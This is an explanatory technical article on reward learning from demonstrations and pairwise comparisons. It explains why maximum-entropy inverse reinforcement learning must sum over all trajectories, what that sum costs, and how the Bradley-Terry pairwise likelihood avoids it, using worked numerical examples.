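# Pairwise and ranking likelihoods in reward learning: avoiding the sum over all trajectories

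## What is being inferred, and from what evidence?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for estimating a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour numerically, from evidence about what people want. Engineers use it when they cannot write the rule themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal may give high scores to behaviour nobody wanted. The evidence is usually either a demonstration, in which a person performs the task, or a comparison, in which a person looks at two attempts and picks the better one. People can still compare attempts when they cannot demonstrate the task, for instance when the robot has many joints and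 a body quite unlike a human one.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to score highly under a given reward function. Reward learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour or judgments. Inverse reinforcement learning is reward learning from demonstrations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as inferring a reward function that explains what an expert did in the environment.

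### A room with a rug

Both fields describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function r that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, and its return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses infinitely long trajectories and shrinks later rewards by a discount factor so that the sum stays finite. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses trajectories of a fixed finite length, for which a plain sum is enough.

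Jeon and colleagues illustrate their ideas with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. A small version with invented numbers illustrates the definitions. Suppose the room is a grid of three rows and five columns, and the robot has six moves to get from the left end of the middle row to the right end. A rug covers two of the three cells in between. The state is the cell the robot occupies, the actions are the four directions, and the trajectory ends when the robot reaches the goal. The owner's reward is −1 for each move, a further −2 for each rug cell the robot enters, and +10 for reaching the goal. The straight route takes four moves and crosses two rug cells, so its return is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. A detour along the top row takes six moves and avoids the rug, so its return is 10 − 6 = 4, and this owner prefers it. An owner who did not mind the rug would prefer the straight route, because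 its return would be 6.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Policy optimization means finding a policy whose trajectories have a high return on average. This is trivial in a room this small once the reward is known, but the robot may have a perfect map of the room and still not know the owner's reward. In simple cases, the missing information is a short list of weights, such as the three that Jeon and colleagues use for staying off the rug, not getting it dirty, and reaching the goal. In larger systems, it is all the parameters of a neural network. The same terms apply to language models, where a trajectory is a prompt together with its response and each action adds a piece of text.

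### From choices to a likelihood

Inferring a reward from an owner's behaviour requires a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. The likelihood of a candidate reward is the probability the model assigns to the observed behaviour, assuming that candidate is the true reward. Reward fitting usually means searching for the candidate with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian would instead multiply the likelihood by a prior and keep a distribution over rewards, but Jeon and colleagues note that this calculation is often intractable and that later work mostly uses the single best fit.

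The simplest forward model would have people always choose the option with the highest return. It is too brittle to learn from, because one careless choice would rule out the true reward for good. The usual replacement is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule after the distribution of the same form in physics. If a person picks one trajectory τ from a choice set C, the set of options open to them, the rule gives that pick the probability

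$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau' \in C} \exp(\beta R(\tau'))}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add to one. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in return. At β = 0, the person picks uniformly at random. As β goes to infinity, the probability of picking the best option goes to one. If β is negative, the person is most likely to pick the worst option.

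In the rug room with β = 1, an owner choosing between the detour and the straight route picks the detour with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), about 0.88. At β = 3, the probability is above 0.99. Now suppose an observer who does not know the reward sees the owner pick the detour, again with β = 1. This choice has probability 0.88 if the owner dislikes the rug and 0.12 if the owner does not mind it, so it favours the first hypothesis by a factor of about 7.4. Probabilities of independent choices multiply, so three such choices favour it by a factor of about 400.

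Jeon and colleagues derive the softmax rule from the idea that people satisfice, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available return by ε on average. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the softmax has the greatest entropy, meaning that it builds in no further assumption about how the person chooses. Each value of ε corresponds to exactly one value of β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. This derivation is not evidence that people err in the pattern the softmax predicts, and there are signs that they do not. Christiano and colleagues had to assume that their judges answered at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better, and the plain softmax makes such mistakes vanishingly rare. The use of summed reward is also open to doubt.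 Knox and colleagues (2022), whose findings *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reviews, found that people's preferences between short stretches of behaviour follow differences in regret, the shortfall from the best behaviour available, more closely than differences in summed reward.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues noticed that the softmax rule covers far more than explicit choices. They treat any informative act as a choice from a set of options, which is often implicit. A modeller has to specify the choice set and a "grounding function" that maps each option to robot behaviour, since only behaviour has a return. If an option corresponds to several possible trajectories, their average return goes into the exponent. The likelihood is always the exponentiated reward of the chosen option divided by the sum of the exponentiated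 rewards of all options in the choice set.

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | Standing still from that moment, or carrying on as planned |
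| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that obey the instruction |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

For a demonstration the choice set contains all possible trajectories, and the likelihood is

$$P(\tau_D) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_D))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\text{all } \tau} \exp(\beta R(\tau))$$

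The denominator Z is the partition function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced this likelihood in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) for tasks where actions have deterministic outcomes, along with an approximate version for tasks where outcomes are random. Under their model, trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and probability rises exponentially with return. They applied it to the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, to learn how drivers weigh road types, speeds and turns. For each trip, the choice set was in principle every path through a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Even the rug room has up to 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, and with twenty moves it would have about a trillion.

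For a comparison, the choice set contains the two trajectories that the judge saw:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_1))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_1)) + \exp(\beta R(\tau_2))}$$

Christiano and colleagues used this formula with β left at 1 and a neural network that predicted the reward. Their judges compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and the return in the formula was the network's predicted reward summed over each clip. Judges took three to five seconds on average to answer.

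The probabilities depend on the choice set as well as the reward. If the rug owner has a third option, a detour along the bottom row with the same return of 4, the probability of picking the top detour falls from 0.88 to 0.47, even though the owner's tastes haven't changed. The odds between the top detour and the straight route stay at 7.4 to 1, because under the softmax, the odds between two options depend only on those two. Using the softmax therefore assumes that people's choices have this property, which is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

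The choice set is known for comparisons, because the experimenter showed it to the judge, but the modeller has to guess it for demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues note that an implicit choice set lets the learner benefit from a person's search through far more options than anyone could display, but that a wrong guess about those options can lead to a wrong reward. For example, a model might treat a taxi driver as having rejected a side street the driver had never heard of. In their taxi experiment, Ziebart and colleagues narrowed the set to a class of reasonably good paths, partly to speed up computation and partly to limit paths that go round in circles.

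A demonstration usually carries more information than a comparison. If the person is perfectly rational, the softmax reduces to a list of inequalities. A comparison gives one inequality, which is that the chosen trajectory's return is at least as high as the other's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this cuts the space of possible weights in two. A demonstration gives an inequality for every other trajectory in the choice set. In the rug world of Jeon and colleagues, choosing a path around the rug over a path across it rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but it leaves the value of the goal open because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out rewards that penalise reaching the goal, since the person could have stopped elsewhere.

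Jeon and colleagues then ran simulations on eight larger grids, four for learning and four for testing, in which an algorithm chose each query to shrink the set of remaining rewards as much as possible. Demonstrations were the better query at first, when the algorithm knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustment. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the result concerns what each kind of answer can reveal in principle, not how the two would compare with noisy judges.

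### Where the models came from

Zermelo published the comparison formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to the history by Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Originally, each item i has a positive strength πᵢ and beats item j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ); writing each strength as exp(βR) gives the version above. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* highlights early applications in food technology, marketing research and sport. In 1959 the psychologist Luce extended the idea to larger choice sets with the axiom that the probability of choosing an item from a subset is its probability in the full set, rescaled so that the subset's probabilities add to one. Hamilton and colleagues show that the axiom holds if and only if every item has a fixed strength and people choose in proportion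 to strength, which for two items is the Bradley-Terry model. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a probability distribution over the r! possible rankings of r objects and applied it to votes in elections. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each of the best item remaining. Ziebart and colleagues derived their exponential formula for demonstrations from the principle of maximum entropy, which comes from statistical physics. Christiano and colleagues, who credit both Bradley and Terry and Luce, brought the pairwise model to deep neural networks and to tasks on the scale of Atari games.

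The likelihoods of a demonstration and of a comparison thus have the same numerator, but the denominator sums over every possible trajectory for a demonstration and over only the few shown to a judge for a comparison. The central questions are how much computation the smaller sum saves and what we can no longer infer about the reward from the data.

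## Why must a demonstration likelihood sum over every trajectory, and what does the sum cost?

A demonstration is evidence about a person's reward only in relation to what else the person could have done, and in the maximum-entropy likelihood the partition function Z makes this comparison. Write θ for the parameters of a candidate reward. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is then

$$\log P_\theta(\tau_D) = \beta R_\theta(\tau_D) - \log Z(\theta)$$

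Reward fitting changes θ in the direction that increases this quantity fastest, which is its gradient. The gradient of log Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z, and each exponential in the sum contributes itself times β∇R. Since exp(βR)/Z is the probability of a trajectory, the result is an average:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau_D) = \beta\left(\nabla R_\theta(\tau_D) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\left[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\right]\right)$$

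Each update raises the return of what the person did and lowers the return of what the current reward predicts the person would do.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the rug room has only three trajectories, the straight route and the two detours. The learner starts with no rug penalty, so their returns are 6, 4 and 4, and at β = 1 the straight route has probability 0.79. The expected number of rug cells per trip is therefore 1.57. The owner's detour crosses no rug cells, so the gradient for the reward per rug cell is 0 − 1.57, and the learner lowers that reward. At the true value of −2, the expected number is 0.13. The reward converges to this value if the owner's average is also 0.13, which means crossing the rug on about one trip in sixteen. If the owner never crosses it, the fitted penalty grows without limit.

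Without Z, the objective would be βR(τ_D) alone, and a neural network could increase it without limit by adding a constant to the reward everywhere, without ranking any trajectory above another. Dividing by Z prevents this, because adding a constant k to every trajectory's return multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(βk) and leaves the likelihood unchanged. The learner can therefore increase the likelihood only by raising the demonstration's return relative to those of the alternatives.

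### Counting trajectories without listing them

Every reward update changes the returns of all 4²⁰ sequences of twenty moves, about 1.1 trillion. In a task with few states, nobody has to list them. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, so all routes that pass through a cell at the same time share the same possible continuations. Dynamic programming computes each shared part once. Let α_t(s) be the sum of exp(β × return so far) over all partial routes that reach cell s after t moves. Then

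$$\alpha_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{(s,a) \to s'} \alpha_t(s)\,\exp(\beta r(s,a))$$

where the sum covers the state-action pairs that lead to s'. If all trajectories have the same length, adding up α over the cells at the last step gives Z. The rug room has 15 cells and so 60 state-action pairs, which makes about 1,200 multiplications for twenty steps. A similar pass backwards from the end supplies the probability of visiting each cell at each step, which the gradient needs.

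Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived exact versions of both passes for random outcomes and for demonstrations of different lengths. With |S| states, |A| actions and a longest demonstration of L steps, the computation in their basic version grows as |S|²|A|L². They made it linear in L by adding a dummy state that no trajectory can leave and padding short demonstrations with visits to that state. They also found, and Ziebart confirmed, that the algorithms Ziebart and colleagues had published only approximate the visiting probabilities when outcomes are random. Exact gradients led to better rewards in their experiments.

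Dynamic programming saves work only if different trajectories reach the same state. A robot arm with seven joints has an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing each of these fourteen numbers into ten bins gives 10¹⁴ states. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, so two responses never share a state again after they differ by a word, and dynamic programming saves almost nothing. A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 pieces.

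### When outcomes are random

If an action can have several outcomes, the probability of a trajectory also depends on luck. The model then multiplies exp(βR(τ)) by the probability of every transition along the trajectory, and the same factors enter Z:

$$Z = \sum_\tau P(s_1)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\exp(\beta R(\tau))$$

Ziebart and colleagues reached this formula by a heuristic argument. Snoswell and colleagues derived it by finding, among all distributions that match the average features of the demonstrations, the one closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to what the environment's own randomness would produce.

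The formula can favor a gamble that is worse on average. Suppose one action gives a return of 1 for certain, while another gives 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.4. With β = 1, the sure option has weight e, about 2.7, and the gamble has weight 0.1e⁴ + 0.9, about 6.4. The model therefore predicts that people gamble 70% of the time and that 86% of the gamblers win, as if people could partly control whether they win.

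Maximum causal entropy, the subject of Gleave and Toyer's primer, avoids this. It counts only the randomness in each action, given what the person has seen so far, and does not change the environment's probabilities. The predicted probability of an action then depends on the average return that follows it, so the gamble's weight becomes e⁰·⁴ and the predicted share of gamblers falls to 35%.

### The sum as a planning problem

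Causal entropy also shows what log Z is. The model gives each state a soft value V(s) and each action in that state a soft action value Q(s, a), which satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \exp(\beta Q(s,a))$$

and a person in state s takes action a with probability exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, give a version that also covers discounting and continuous actions.

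If outcomes are certain, the log-probability of a trajectory is the sum over its steps of β(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)). Each V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the start, and the value after the final step is zero. What remains is

$$\log P(\tau) = \beta R(\tau) - \beta V(s_0)$$

so log Z equals βV(s₀), the soft value of the starting state times β. When outcomes are random, the terms cancel in the same way on average over the demonstrator's trips.

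V(s₀) is the best score that any policy can reach when the score is its average return plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices. For the three routes through the rug room under the owner's true reward, V(s₀) is log(e² + 2e⁴), about 4.76 at β = 1. The best single route has a return of 4, and the other 0.76 comes from spreading trips over several routes. As β grows, this extra amount shrinks to zero and V(s₀) becomes the return of the best plan. To know log Z, a learner must therefore solve the task under the candidate reward, and it must solve the task again whenever the reward changes. Chen and colleagues write the whole fitting problem as

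$$\min_r \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \frac{1}{\beta}H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[R]$$

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy π. The maximization over policies is the planning problem inside each reward update.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, standard methods need a number of interactions that grows as |A|^T for a task with T steps and |A| actions, if the learner has to discover by trial and error how the environment responds. They need this many just to bring their policy's shortfall from the demonstrator below half of the best achievable return. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a tree of paths. Even if the current reward is high only along the demonstrator's path, an ordinary reinforcement learner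 has to try every other path to find out that it is bad. Dynamic programming would not help, because the tree has about as many states as paths.

Swamy and colleagues object that the standard method imitates an expert by solving a task from scratch many times, even though imitation should be the easier problem.

### Estimating Z with a learned sampler

When the exact sum is out of reach, a learner can estimate it from a sample of trajectories. If a sampler produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ), then

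$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\left[\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{q(\tau)}\right]$$

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory, a technique called importance sampling. If the sampler almost never produces some trajectory with a high return, the estimate is usually too low and jumps when that trajectory appears. The ideal sampler draws trajectories in proportion to exp(βR), because every term in the average then equals Z and one sample is enough. But this sampler is the softmax policy for the current reward, so finding it means solving the same planning problem.

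Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, train the sampler and the reward side by side so that neither has to be finished before the other can improve. They work with costs, which are negative rewards, and set β to 1. In terms of rewards, the procedure is:

1. Start with a controller for the robot, either a random one or one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller and add its trajectories to a pool that holds all earlier samples.
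3. Draw a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch from the pool, and copy the demonstrations into the pool batch. Give each trajectory in the pool batch a weight of exp(R)/q, divided by the total of these weights. Adjust the reward network to raise the returns of the demonstrations and to lower the returns of the pool batch in proportion to the weights. Repeat with fresh batches.
4. Improve the controller under the new reward with one step of policy optimization. A limit on the size of the step keeps the controller from chasing a poor early reward, and an entropy bonus pulls it towards the ideal sampler.
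5. Go back to step 2, and at the end keep both the reward and the controller.

The pool mixes trajectories from many versions of the controller, so the q in each weight is the average of those versions' densities. The density of the human demonstrations is unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximate it with a single Gaussian.

The method often breaks if the demonstrations are not copied into the pool batch. The reward network can then raise the returns of the demonstrations while the estimate of Z, which is computed from other trajectories, hardly changes. The estimated likelihood can grow without bound, just as it would with no Z at all. Earlier researchers had also proposed leaving out the weights, but Finn and colleagues found that this failed to recover a good reward on a toy problem with a known answer.

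They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In the task of placing a plate in a dish rack, the trained controller succeeded every time, as did controllers optimized afterwards on the learned reward. An earlier method that draws its samples from a fixed distribution never succeeded. In a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the trained controller succeeded 84.7% of the time and the earlier method 10%, but a new controller optimized from the learned reward alone succeeded only 34% of the time. The learned reward explained the demonstrations only in the region that the sampler had explored, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward in such cases. This is a serious limitation, because one of the main reasons to infer a reward is to reuse it in new situations.

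In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed that guided cost learning is mathematically equivalent to a form of generative adversarial network. Such a network has a generator that produces imitations and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real data. In guided cost learning, the sampler is the generator, and the discriminator contains the reward and an adjustable number that converges to an estimate of Z. The sampler's training objective is the learned return plus entropy, so the method still requires reinforcement learning, but spreads it over the course of reward fitting.

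### Two sums at once

A Bayesian learner meets a second sum. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of θ after a demonstration is

$$P(\theta \mid \tau_D) = \frac{P(\tau_D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\int P(\tau_D \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule sums over all possible rewards, and each likelihood in it contains its own Z, which sums over all possible trajectories. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable.

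The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, the usual tool for Bayesian problems, removes only the sum over rewards. At each step, it proposes a reward θ′ near the current reward θ and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of P(θ′ | τ_D) to P(θ | τ_D). In the long run, it samples each reward in proportion to its probability. The denominator of Bayes' theorem is the same for both rewards, so it cancels from the ratio. The sums over trajectories, Z(θ) and Z(θ′), differ, so they stay in the ratio, each raised to the power K if there are K independent demonstrations.

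In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) group roboticists' earlier ways of handling Z into three approaches: ignoring it, averaging over sampled trajectories, and using the maximum. They compare these on a robot learning how to hold a cup. The person shows one angle s between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 (vertical), and the robot starts with two equally likely rewards: −5(s + 1), which is highest when the cup is horizontal, and −(π/2 − s), which is highest when it is vertical.

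Suppose the person demonstrates a perfectly horizontal cup. Its return is −5 under the horizontal reward and about −1.6 under the vertical one. A robot that ignores Z compares only these two returns and, at β = 1, assigns a 97% probability to the person wanting the cup vertical. The exact calculation gives a 95% probability that the person wants it horizontal, because it includes Z, the only term that reflects that −5 is the best return available under the horizontal reward and −1.6 is the worst under the vertical one.

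Hoegerman and Losey's first proposition is that ignoring Z does no harm if Z is the same for every candidate reward. Their second is that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length one, Z is constant if and only if the feature totals of all possible trajectories form a sphere around zero. This condition is not quite right. Z is constant if the feature totals are spread in the same way in every direction. A solid ball can meet this condition, and a sphere with most trajectories on one side does not. Their practical conclusion still holds because real tasks rarely have this symmetry.

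Averaging replaces Z with the mean of exp(βR) over trajectories drawn uniformly at random. The mean differs from Z only by a factor of the trajectory space's volume, which cancels, and the estimate improves with more samples. The remaining approach replaces Z with its largest term, the exponentiated return of the best trajectory. In the cup example at β = 1, this gives horizontal an 83% probability, which is the right conclusion but with too little confidence. The third and fourth propositions concern nearly perfect demonstrators. As β goes to infinity, the error from using the maximum vanishes because the best trajectory dominates Z, and the maximum does at least as well as averaging because a finite random sample can miss that trajectory. For noisy demonstrators, averaging was more accurate in the cup example. Using the maximum also requires finding the best trajectory for every candidate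 reward, which again involves planning.

Hoegerman and Losey's own proposal borrows a method from statistics called double Metropolis-Hastings. Whenever the algorithm proposes a reward θ′, an inner random walk over trajectories generates an artificial demonstration τ′ that fits θ′. The ratio that decides acceptance becomes

$$\frac{P(\theta')}{P(\theta)} \cdot \frac{P(\tau_D \mid \theta')\,P(\tau' \mid \theta)}{P(\tau_D \mid \theta)\,P(\tau' \mid \theta')}$$

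Z(θ) and Z(θ′) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and don't need to be estimated. However, every proposal requires an inner random walk, and the cancellation gives the right answer only if that walk is long enough for τ′ to be a fair draw from the model. With K demonstrations, an exact version would also need K artificial ones. Hoegerman and Losey's rule uses a single τ′ K times, which still cancels the Z terms but does not in general lead to the exact distribution over rewards.

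The method nonetheless did best in their experiments. They simulated 100 people in each of three tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee), with three demonstrations per person. Ignoring Z gave the largest errors in every task, and double Metropolis-Hastings gave the smallest. The simulated people followed the softmax rule exactly, so these results test the calculation and not the model of human choice. Ten volunteers then corrected a real robot arm by hand in three tasks. When the algorithms accounted for how each correction builds on the last, double Metropolis-Hastings again gave lower errors than the other three approaches, and the robot's motion was closer to what the volunteers meant to teach. All of these rewards had two to four features, and in the simulations the robot had an accurate model of its surroundings, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work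 with a neural-network reward.

### Making the inner loop cheaper

According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms still alternate between two coupled steps. Much recent work aims to reduce the computation needed for the policy step. Demonstrations can help with this because they show which states a good policy visits.

Swamy and colleagues start the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations, so it does not have to find them on its own. One of their algorithms trains a policy for the last time step first and then works backwards. It needs at most on the order of T³|A|² interactions at each time step, where standard methods can need |A|^T. Errors can build up, however. If the policy is off by ε per step on average in training, its total return can fall short of the demonstrator's by as much as εT², because an early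 mistake can lead to states that the demonstrator never visited. Their practical algorithm mixes these starts with ordinary ones to limit the problem, and it learned faster than standard methods on simulated control tasks.

Starting from chosen states is easy in a simulator, but *The Virtues of Pessimism* points out that it is impractical when a real robot is difficult to put into a particular state. The paper recommends making the learner pessimistic about the value of actions that lead away from the demonstrated states, so that it spends less time exploring them. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) uses a simpler method, which mixes the expert's steps into the stored experience the learner trains on and uses the expert's next action when estimating a state's value. Both changes sped up learning on a standard set of simulated bodies.

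*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) instead simplifies the estimate of log Z. It replaces the logarithm of an average with an upper bound, which reduces the loss to the average return of the sampled trajectories minus that of the demonstrations. The learner can then update the reward after each demonstration, using one sampled trajectory. The bound can be very loose, by roughly the whole range of returns that the network can produce. The simplified loss also weights all samples equally, which matches the true gradient only if they already come from the softmax policy for the current reward, so the method still depends on its policy step. Averaged over training, its return on Mountain Car was 68% of the expert's, against 25% for the best competitor, but on Hopper it was practically level with the best competitor. All methods in the comparison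 used the same controller, chosen because it suits learning from one demonstration at a time.

Chen and colleagues do away with the alternation. They first train a diffusion policy, which imitates the expert by turning random noise into actions step by step. The policy learns the slope of the log-probability, which is how much it changes when the action changes slightly. For an expert who follows the softmax rule, this slope is β times the slope of Q, since V does not depend on the action. The slopes determine Q up to an unknown constant in each state, so a separate stage estimates these constants. The reward at each step is then Q minus the discounted average V of the next state. They report training two to three times faster than the fastest competing methods on simulated mazes, kitchen tasks, a robot hand and a pushing task, with rewards that were as good or better.

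Swamy and colleagues had already objected to an older family of methods that also obtain rewards from Q. Unlike a reward, Q depends on how the environment responds to actions, so the learner uses data to learn these responses and then has to subtract them. The normalizing sum also remains in the loop-free method. To get V from Q, Chen and colleagues must average exp(βQ) over all actions in a state. When actions are continuous, they cannot calculate this average exactly, so they train another network to estimate it from samples.

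## How does a pairwise comparison remove the sum?

The methods above keep the normalizing sum Z in some form, because a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done. A judge who compares two trajectories chooses only between those two, so the probability of the choice does not contain Z.

### Conditioning on the pair

Suppose a person choosing freely among all trajectories would pick τ with probability exp(βR(τ))/Z. If we learn that the choice was either τ₁ or τ₂, the probability that it was τ₁ is

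$$\frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_1)+P(\tau_2)} = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_1))/Z}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_1))/Z + \exp(\beta R(\tau_2))/Z} = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_1))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_1)) + \exp(\beta R(\tau_2))}$$

Every term has the same Z under it, so Z cancels and leaves the Bradley-Terry model. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(βR(τ₁)) gives an equivalent form,

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

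where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two returns matters.

Nothing in this derivation is approximate. A learner that samples Z, or replaces it with its largest term, is estimating the demonstration likelihood and usually gets it somewhat wrong. The pair formula is the exact likelihood for a different question, namely which of these two trajectories the person would choose. The two likelihoods are related by

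$$P(\tau_1) = P(\tau_1 \mid \tau_1 \text{ or } \tau_2) \times P(\tau_1 \text{ or } \tau_2)$$

The probability of choosing τ₁ or τ₂ from all trajectories still contains Z. A demonstration is evidence about this probability, but a judge's answer is not, because the experimenter picked the pair.

Applying the softmax directly to a choice set of two, as before, gives the same formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) identifies this as Christiano and colleagues' reason for using the formula.

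### What one update needs

Reward fitting minimizes the negative log-probability of the judge's answers. For a chosen trajectory τ⁺ and a rejected one τ⁻, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss with β = 1 as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(\tau^+) - R_\theta(\tau^-)\big)$$

Let p be the probability that the current reward gives to the judge's actual choice. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the loss falls fastest in the direction

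$$-\nabla \mathcal{L} = (1-p)\big(\nabla R_\theta(\tau^+) - \nabla R_\theta(\tau^-)\big)$$

Any other β multiplies the whole expression. The update raises the return of the chosen trajectory and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is larger when the choice was more unexpected. It equals the demonstration gradient when these two trajectories are the only possible ones.

In the rug room, a learner that starts with no rug penalty gives the straight route a return of 6 and the detour a return of 4. If the owner picks the detour, the learner's probability p for that choice is 0.12. The detour crosses no rug cells and the straight route crosses two, so the gradient for the reward per rug cell is 0.88 × (0 − 2) = −1.76. At the true value of −2, the gradient is −0.24 when the owner picks the detour and +1.76 when the owner picks the straight route. The owner picks the straight route about one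 time in eight, so the gradients cancel on average and the fit converges to −2.

To make such an update, the learner adds up the predicted rewards along two recorded trajectories and calculates how each total depends on θ. It needs no model of the environment, no policy and no new trajectories (rollouts). Two clips of T steps require 2T reward evaluations. For a language model, the learner scores two responses instead of all 10⁴⁷⁰ possible ones.

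The saving is especially large for a Bayesian learner, which has to evaluate the likelihood of many candidate rewards. A standard Bayesian method has to work out the best behaviour under each candidate, which can take hours or days for Atari games played from images. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses the pairwise likelihood instead. Its method trains most of a neural network in advance, freezes it, and lets only the weights w of the last layer vary. The return of a trajectory is then w multiplied by a fixed list of feature totals, which the method calculates once. It drew 100,000 samples from the distribution over rewards in five minutes on a laptop. At one hour per candidate, the standard method would take more than eleven years. The frozen features account for part of this speed, but without the pairwise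 likelihood each candidate would still require planning. The problem is also no longer doubly intractable, because the only sum left is the one over rewards, which ordinary Metropolis-Hastings removes.

### A trajectory that nobody showed the judge

Let trajectories A, B and C have returns of 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 11.11. A person demonstrates A with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, and a judge prefers A to B with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. Now suppose a fourth trajectory, D, with a return of 3, was possible all along. Its exponential is 20.09, more than the other three combined.

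| | Only A, B and C possible | D possible too |
|---|---|---|
| Partition function Z | 11.11 | 31.19 |
| Probability of demonstrating A | 0.665 | 0.237 |
| Probability of demonstrating A or B | 0.910 | 0.324 |
| Probability that A beats B | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Comparing A with B takes little computation because the calculation does not involve trajectory D. A learner that fits demonstrations has to find D, perhaps among a trillion trajectories, before it can calculate the probability of A. It also has to determine whether the person could have produced D. *I Know What You Meant (2020)* describes a robot that infers the wrong reward because it overestimates what its teacher can do. Comparing A with B avoids this mistake.

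For the same reason, the learner learns nothing about D from the comparison. The loss does not contain R(D), so a return of 3 and a return of −100 fit the judge's answer equally well. In a neural network, R(D) still changes during training because all trajectories share the same weights, but no answer about A and B corrects it if it becomes far too high. When fitting demonstrations, a very high R(D) would increase Z, and the next update would lower R(D) if the learner had found D.

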